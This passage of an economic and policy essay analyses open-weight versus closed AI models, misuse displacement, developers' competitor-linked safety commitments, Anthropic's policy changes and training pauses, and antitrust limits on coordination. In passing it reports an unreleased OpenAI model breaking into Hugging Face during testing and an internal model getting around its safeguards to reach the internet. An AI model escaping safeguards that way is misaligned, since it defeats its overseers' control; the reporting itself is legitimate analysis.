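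In that model, the leader stays ahead but earns less. A closed AI developer can charge at most the cost of running the best open model, plus the value of its capability lead to the customer and the customer's switching cost. If the lead is worth $10 a month and the switching cost is equivalent to $5 a month, the limit is $15 a month above the running cost. A better open model lowers this limit even if nobody switches to it. Developers of open AI models can also use distillation, an advantage that Linux lacked.

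In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) doubt that openness alone will keep the AI market competitive. They argue that incumbents will keep control through complementary assets, the expensive things a company needs besides the model, such as computing power and access to customers. They expected that open AI might depend on a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against other large firms. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have since all published weights, which supports the prediction. It also means that cheap models can leave the market for chips and cloud services as concentrated as before, or more so.

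### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Users could read the model's reasoning, and its API price was about 96% below that of OpenAI's o1. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors seem to have feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Nvidia now argues the opposite, that such models and chips are complements.

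R1 affected other developers more than it affected customers' work. When it was released, it was 130 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used it for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. Rivals still had to respond to R1 because it showed how soon a free model might be good enough.

On January 31, 2025, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On August 5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, on several tests. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was better than both open models, and kept it closed. A leading company gives up little by releasing a model about as good as those others already offer for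 free, because R is small for that model even though it is large for the company's best one.

Meta has changed its access policy twice. It made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses in July 2023. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that openness didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. Llama 3.1, released that month, was only 71 days behind the best closed model. In April 2026, after spending heavily on a new AI laboratory, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, and it later sold access to it through an API.

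Meta then returned to open release with a new open-weight model on August 10, 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted lower barriers to open models in the United States so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark itself on October 15.

These reversals fit C > R + L. R rises when a company believes it has a model that people will pay for, and falls when someone else offers a similar one for free. Kimi K3 became such a free alternative in July, a few weeks before Meta's August release. By December, Muse Spark Open was also well behind the leaders, scoring 28.1 on a private set of software tasks in Amazon (2026), compared with 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. Meta therefore had little to lose by giving it away. Politics may also have mattered, because Washington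 was considering limits on Chinese models and an American company could present open release as the patriotic answer.

### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers, on July 24, 2026. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Four days before the letter, there were reports of a renewed push in the Trump administration to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

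The signers argued that open weights spread access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accepted that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir were among the first to sign, along with the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that these three would gain most from a crackdown. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft resells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Still, most of the first signers would benefit from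 cheap models, because they sell chips, servers or software, or invest in companies that build on AI.

OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) named it among 32 signers. Google and SpaceX had also signed by Monday, July 27, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon is on the longer list that Microsoft published later.

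Masnick thinks OpenAI and Google changed their minds because their absence was getting so much attention. The timing supports him, since nothing else about open weights changed that weekend. Signing also required little of them, because both had already published some open-weight models and the letter didn't oblige anyone to publish another. Staying out became harder with each new signature. Three missing companies could look like a disagreement within the industry, but once only Anthropic was missing, it attracted all the criticism. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that the whole technology industry "save for Anthropic" had come out in favour of open-source AI.

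Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on July 27 why Anthropic hadn't signed. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, help competition in some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might be able to use a capable model quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

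Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics had accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The measures he supports would also help Anthropic commercially. Less distillation would slow the followers, and an open model might have more trouble passing a safety test because anyone can remove its safeguards. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic, and it had warned about misuse long before Kimi K3 threatened its sales. His proposals are consistent with both commercial and safety motives, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism by signing, as OpenAI and Google did, which suggests that its disagreement was at least partly sincere.

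### How large the gap is

Open models catch up in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models at its release. The lag had grown to 93 days by early December because a month had passed without a better open model. Raschka's figures for earlier releases also show uneven progress. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, a shorter lag than R1's but a longer one than Llama 3.1's in 2024.

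The gap also depends on the task. On December 1, Amazon published scores for Ergo and its competitors. The first two tests in the table are public. The other two use private tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training data. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
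| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| GDPval-AA (knowledge work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| AI SWE (private software tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The open models are about as good as the closed ones on the public tests but far behind on the private tests. This may be because developers train their models for the kinds of problems in well-known tests, or because the private tasks are harder. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, and Ergo's lead over Kimi on Amazon's own work may not carry over to other companies. But that bias should make Ergo look closer to the closed models, so the remaining deficit is believable.

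Open models' main weakness seems to be long tasks. The organisation METR rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with a 4.4-month lead they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. According to Mozilla, both kinds of model can do jobs of under eight hours, but closed models have an advantage on jobs of eight to twelve hours.

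Long documents are another weak point. In a test that required models to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that reviews thousands of pages of evidence would notice that difference, and law firms have more reason than most customers to keep their data private.

### Many tokens, less money

Open models process most of the text on some platforms. On OpenRouter, their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open models' share reached 56% in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel.

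Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending on OpenRouter. If open models process 78% of the tokens, customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, so they probably use the two kinds for different work. By November, automated agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. Agents reread the same material many times during a task, so a low price per token matters a lot. A customer may use a cheap open model for thousands of routine steps and pay for a closed one only when the work is difficult.

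These figures probably overstate open models' share of the whole market. People use a service like OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, while many large companies buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and notes that the largest clouds don't seem to publish separate figures for open models. Use of open models that companies run themselves is even harder to measure, because nobody outside the company sees the traffic. This use could be larger than the data from these services suggests, and it matters most for data retention.

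### What it takes to run one

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model would need about 1,600 gigabytes, so it fits on them only if compressed. Two desktop computers may be enough for one programmer or a small team, but not for a bank with thousands of employees.

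A larger company that runs the model itself has to rent or buy servers and pay people to maintain them, however much it uses the model. Suppose this costs $40,000 a month. In the week of November 9, agents on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens. At that price, the company would have to process more than 300 billion tokens a month before running its own model became cheaper. That is almost four million requests of the average size for agents in October, and $40,000 might not buy enough servers to handle them. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, also finds that running Ergo oneself costs more, and describes businesses that accept the expense to keep their data in house.

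Cost is one of several obstacles to using open models. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning regular use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often. Asked about their difficulties with open models, 27% named computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

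Mozilla also compared people who had given up on open models with those who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had given up were more likely to mention operational problems. Mozilla concludes that better tools would help more than better models. It supports open source, so it has some interest in that conclusion. The comparison also excludes developers who never tried an open model, which may include those who need the most capable model.

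### Why companies that want control still buy closed models

The earlier condition for leaving a strict developer was c > g + s, where c is what storage costs the customer. A company that would have to run its own model needs

c > g + s + h,

where h is the extra cost of running the model, including staff. In the earlier example, c was at most $100,000 a year, and customers left once it exceeded a g + s of $30,000. If the only alternative is a company-run model and h is $80,000, nobody leaves, because c would have to exceed $110,000. Open models therefore put less pressure on a strict developer than another closed developer with loose terms does, at least until hosting becomes cheaper or easier.

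A company that runs its own model also takes on work that a closed provider would otherwise do. Mozilla lists ZDR among the features closed providers include by default, along with SOC 2 security audits and support for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A hospital with its own model has to show its auditors that the system is secure, decide who may read the logs, and fix any flaws itself. Rob Gregory, the security executive at Optiv, told Forlini that such companies are "trading control for responsibility". This extra work may be why so many developers in Mozilla's survey named compliance as an obstacle, even though privacy is one of the main reasons to use an open model.

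The strongest open models also come from China, which made them a legal risk for American companies in July, when officials were considering a ban. Ergo gives those companies an American alternative, but in early December it was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Closed providers offer some kinds of control. A bank that only wants to keep its records away from suppliers can use OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both reduce c without making the bank give up the best model, but neither protects a company from losing access to the model. Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June, whereas a company with its own copy of an open model can run it for as long as it has the machines.

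## Where misuse goes, and promises tied to rivals' conduct

A bank that dislikes one developer's terms can buy from a looser rival or run an open-weight model, and a criminal has much the same choices. If everyone a strict developer turns away gets equally good help elsewhere, the developer loses customers without reducing harm. Developers know this, and several have made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do.

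### Harms set by the loosest supplier

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen builds a dike along his own piece of coast. The sea floods the whole island through the lowest dike, so a citizen gains nothing by building higher than his neighbour's lowest dike. Other public goods depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. Hal Varian applied this distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). If reliability depends on the weakest link, the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost of effort sets the level for everybody. If it depends on total effort, the participant with the most to gain does the work and the others free-ride.

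AI misuse can be of either kind. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model to provide it, so the risk depends on whichever capable model has the loosest safeguards. Phishing consists of many separate frauds, and a developer that stops some of them spares some victims, as long as the fraudsters don't switch to another model. A cautious developer can reduce phishing by improving its own safeguards, but it may do more to reduce the risk of a biological weapon by getting its laxest rival to improve.

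### How much displacement matters

Suppose abusers make 100 attempts to misuse a strict developer's model, which blocks 80 of them. A looser rival blocks only 20% of the attempts that reach it. Let x be the share of blocked attempts that abusers repeat at the rival. The number that succeed somewhere is

20 + 80x × 0.8 = 20 + 64x.

If the strict developer loosened its terms and blocked only 20 attempts, the number would be

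80 + 20x × 0.8 = 80 + 16x.

| Blocked attempts that move to the rival | Successes if the developer is strict | Successes if it is loose | Prevented by strict terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Half | 52 | 88 | 36 |
| All | 84 | 96 | 12 |

Displaced misuse therefore removes most of the benefit in the worst case, but not all of it, because abusers face two filters and each stops some of them. The remaining benefit disappears if abusers keep trying at the rival until they succeed. It also disappears if they know which developer is looser and go straight there, because 80 of the 100 attempts then succeed whatever the strict developer does.

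The rival's response can matter more than the restriction. If all the blocked attempts move to the rival and the rival also starts to block 80%, 36 attempts succeed instead of 84. Persuading the rival to match prevents 48 successes, four times as many as the strict developer prevents alone.

### What developers can see

A developer sees the requests it blocks and the accounts it closes, but not what the owner of a closed account does next. Its threat reports, which describe abuse it has found, can show that attackers use several suppliers, but not how many attackers moved to another supplier because of a block.

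In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that two criminal chatbots offered under the name WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. In October, OpenAI described hacking and influence groups that used ChatGPT alongside other developers' models. In November, Google's security analysts reported that a Russian group's malware, PROMPTSTEAL, used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on victims' computers.

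These cases show that substitutes exist and that attackers know about them. They don't give a value for x, since the Russian group may have chosen Qwen for convenience without ever trying a stricter model. Some abusers also return to the same developer under another name. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers used 24,000 fraudulent accounts, they went to great trouble to copy Claude when they could have copied a weaker model more easily.

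Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of their 574 observations, while in 27% the benefit spread to places or targets that the measure didn't cover. When crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the measure. Displacement is probably more common in AI, because switching to another chatbot takes a minute and is easier than finding another street to burgle. A casual user may still give up after a refusal, but a state's hacking team will presumably try another model.

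Developers could measure x more directly. When one of them tightens its rules on a known date, as Anthropic did when it began asking some users for ID around April 2026, its rivals could check whether similar abuse of their own models rose in the following weeks. They would need to compare any rise with the trend in kinds of abuse that the new rule didn't affect, because misuse may be growing everywhere. The developer that tightened its rules can't do this alone, since the evidence is in its rivals' records.

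### Weaker substitutes and lost time

The loosest supplier sets the risk only for abilities that its model has. The example assumes that the rival's model is as useful to an abuser as the strict developer's. Suppose instead that a success with the rival's model does half as much harm. Even if every blocked attempt moves to the rival, total harm is 20 + 32 = 52 when the developer is strict and 80 + 8 = 88 when it is loose, so strict terms prevent 36 units of harm instead of 12.

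For the same reason, leading developers have the most to gain by restricting what only their newest models can do. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. An attacker without access to the best closed models would have to wait about that long for an equally capable open model, and software companies could use that time to fix flaws. If leading developers restricted every release this way, attackers would always have older capabilities than defenders.

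How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it and, as Commey warns, on whether attackers find a substitute first. A six-month delay also gives less protection in biology, where defences take longer to build. To show that a restriction is pointless, a critic has to show that abusers can quickly switch to a substitute that is about as good.

### Racing to build and competing to sell

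*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled rivals cutting corners on safety well before the present disputes over access. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

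Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − a. Its expected payoff is then about s − a, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore cuts corners if e × s is greater than a, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

s = a / e, up to a maximum of 1.

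With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader be completely safe. As in the game over access terms, a capability lead allows a developer to be more careful.

Armstrong and his colleagues find that more teams and greater enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In the two-team example, the follower knows exactly how much safety it must sacrifice to overtake the leader.

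*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rivals who compete for a powerful technology and can gain an advantage by accepting more risk of an accident. New safety knowledge makes a given pace less dangerous, but it also gives each rival a reason to go faster. Under some conditions, the rivals speed up so much that the risk stays the same or rises. As an illustration, suppose a rival's accident risk is 10%, risk rises in proportion to speed, and new knowledge halves the risk at any given speed. A rival that then doubles its speed is back at 10%, and one that triples it is at 15%.

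Access can work similarly. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Better safeguards then allowed it to sell Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards make each user's access less dangerous, but there are far more users, so total misuse could fall or rise, depending on which change is larger.

But competition over access differs from the race model, in which developers get one chance and a single disaster ruins everyone. A developer doesn't win the whole market by offering looser terms for a month. It can usually reverse a decision about access, unless it has published a model's weights, and customers can compare its published terms with a rival's. Harm also usually comes in separate incidents, some of which cost the careless developer money. Access competition should therefore be easier to stabilise, because developers can watch what happens and respond.

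The two contests are still connected, because a developer funds its next model partly with revenue from the last one. A developer that loses customers over its access terms will therefore have less to spend on the race.

### Three kinds of promise

Developers have dealt with this problem by tying commitments in their safety policies to competitors' conduct. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three such commitments. This is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

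OpenAI announced a different kind of clause when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the announcement in full. Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| Developer | What sets off the clause | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Anthropic in the lead" | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
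| Anthropic, "Competitors have strong safety measures" | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make "strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic, "General upleveling" | A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
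| OpenAI | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Adjust its own requirements, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Decide whether to follow its own protocols |

Anthropic's clauses make the company stricter when rivals are careful or far behind, while OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. OpenAI would do so only if it first confirmed rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, judged that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause anyway.

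The clause may not last in this form. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. On September 1, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra. It had also begun requiring monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. A rival without such monitoring can get about a fifth more work from the same machines, which gives a developer that does monitor a considerable temptation to invoke a clause like this one.

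Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has made no binding promise to delay if it and a careless rival are both close to building such a model, because it then isn't clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. This is also when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

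Developers can also change the thresholds. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then at version 3.0, defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition twice by July and acknowledged that it had been hard to put into practice. Some revision is reasonable because nobody has measured this ability before, but Anthropic decides what would trigger a delay and would also be harmed by one.

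### When rivals can see each other's conduct

In the coordination game, with a sensitive share of 20%, a developer stays strict only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be strict too. A competitor-linked promise can help by raising that estimate. Even a threat to loosen safeguards if a rival does can help. Shops that promise to match any competitor's price can keep prices high, because a competitor that cuts its price expects to win few customers. OpenAI's clause could similarly discourage careless releases, if a rival expects OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards in response and keep its customers. The threat works only on a rival that would rather have both developers strict than both loose.

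All of this depends on what developers can see of their rivals' conduct. Anyone can read a rival's retention terms or test what its model refuses to do. But outsiders can't easily find out how well it protects its weights or whether its staff act on internal warnings. Anthropic's promises to delay depend largely on this hidden conduct, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies.

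In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level of planned safeguards and promises to go higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This change matters when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it then stays at the lower level, whereas the old rule would have kept the strong safeguards in place.

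Suppose a developer has four competitors, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of getting convincing evidence that each one is. Its chance of getting that evidence for all four is only 41%. If it raises its safeguards only when it has that evidence for all four, it will usually not raise them, even though every competitor is careful.

The opposite rule is vulnerable to false alarms. If the developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a given competitor has loosened its safeguards, it has a 19% chance of making this mistake about at least one of the four. If it then loosens its own safeguards, the others see a real loosening and may respond. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first reduces this risk, though OpenAI does the confirming itself.

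OpenAI's condition that an adjustment mustn't meaningfully increase overall risk creates a further problem. Suppose an abuser tries each of five developers once, and each blocks 80% of attempts independently. The abuser has a 67% chance of getting past at least one. If one developer cuts its blocking rate to 20%, that chance rises by about 25 percentage points, to 92%. A second developer that does the same adds about 6 points, and a third adds less than 2. Each later developer can truthfully claim that its own change makes little difference. Likewise, none of them can reduce the risk much by becoming strict again alone.

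If Anthropic cites its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish an analysis of their abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements make it harder to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse, but they don't stop the company from going ahead.

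### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to hold back the training and release of any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable. The promise seemed not to depend on anyone else's conduct, and many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such commitment.

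Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Pausing alone could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

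The argument has the same weakness as the claim that misuse simply moves elsewhere. It is strongest if rivals would fully replace whatever the cautious developer gives up, and weaker if a pause slows the whole field even slightly or persuades others to be more careful. Every developer that believes itself more responsible than the rest can also make this argument. If all of them accept it, none of them will pause, although each might have been willing to if the others did.

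Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to implement some of the old policy's safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest standard for protecting model weights wasn't currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

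Anthropic also said the old policy had partly succeeded, because it had pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. That is good evidence that written frameworks spread, but a company can copy a framework without adopting equally strong safeguards.

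Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, while its defenders reply that the promise was always conditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, notes that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

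Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In the 2023 version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The next version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, while the promise was in the summary.

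The defenders are therefore right about the text, but the critics can fairly complain about the impression it gave. Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a reputation for having made a binding commitment, and by Williams and Freund's account it didn't correct that impression. Its credibility also matters to its current strategy, because a promise to match careful rivals influences them only if they believe it.

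Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise openly and offer regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals in return. They prefer this option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards.

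Williams and Freund still worry that a report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway will attract much less attention than a pause, which would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They think Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals do, for instance a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

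In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February change as one of their reasons.

### Delays that no clause required

Twelve days after that declaration, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

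If the race is that close, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first clause requires. Amodei didn't present the delay as a response to any rival's conduct, and he said no safety incident had prompted it. So dropping the general promise to pause hasn't stopped Anthropic from pausing. But outsiders couldn't have relied on the delay in advance, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

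Anthropic had also restricted access by pausing the general release of some new models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, according to Amodei, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies acknowledged that such delays hurt their competitive position.

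Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't show that the delay did the company no harm, because investors may have been reacting to other news, or may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good examples spread through a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it favours his company's strategy. If he is right, a strict developer can gain staff as well as lose customers, and rivals can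 learn why those people chose it without inspecting its internal conduct.

Amodei accepts that the method works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the company draws others into a faster race for too little in return. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, another strong team can make the race closer and more dangerous, and it has to raise its rivals' standards enough to compensate.

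Fear of falling behind limits how far any developer will go alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would hand China the lead. Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of the size of this effect. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The wait may be shorter partly because Anthropic is being cautious in a first trial, but a company that expected its rivals to wait too could wait longer with less risk of falling behind.

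## Agreements, competition law and government rules

Some developers would keep strict terms if they were sure their rivals would too. Agreeing on terms would be the simplest way to make sure, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even for the sake of safety. They can still decide independently to match one another's terms, exchange information about attackers, or ask a government to impose the same rule on all of them.

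### Copying a rival or agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that reads a rival's terms and adopts the same ones hasn't made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can't go ahead just because rivals behaved alike. The plaintiff also needs facts that point to an agreement, such as private talks shortly before the change, or conduct that would have cost each company money unless the others did the same.

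In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993) that parallel conduct alone proves a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains it. Private contact between rivals can also help prove one, and in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) the court held that a single meeting could be enough.

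In the two-developer game, B's decision to match a strict A is easier to explain without collusion when the sensitive share, σ, is small. At σ = 0.2, B earns more by matching than by undercutting, so it has its own reason to match. At σ = 0.3, B would earn 3 more by undercutting, and a court might wonder why it didn't. B could answer that it expected A to loosen in response. Under US law, rivals may anticipate one another's reactions as long as they don't agree on them.

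Three hypothetical cases show where the line falls.

If OpenAI had read Anthropic's June announcement and introduced its own 30-day storage rule in July, that would almost certainly have been lawful in both places. Announcing that it would adopt the rule if Google did would have been riskier. In 2004, the head of Valassis, an American printer of coupon inserts, described on an earnings call the conditions on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude. Safety promises that depend on rivals' conduct are a little like his statement, though they concern safeguards instead of prices and have an obvious purpose besides reducing competition.

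Anthropic might send OpenAI the technical signs of an attack it has just stopped. US agencies announced in 2014 that well-designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to break antitrust law, and a 2015 law with an expiry date exempted exchanges about cyber threats. But if Anthropic's staff also mention in the same conversation that the company plans to end zero data retention (ZDR) in March, they have told a rival about future terms of sale, which competition authorities treat very differently.

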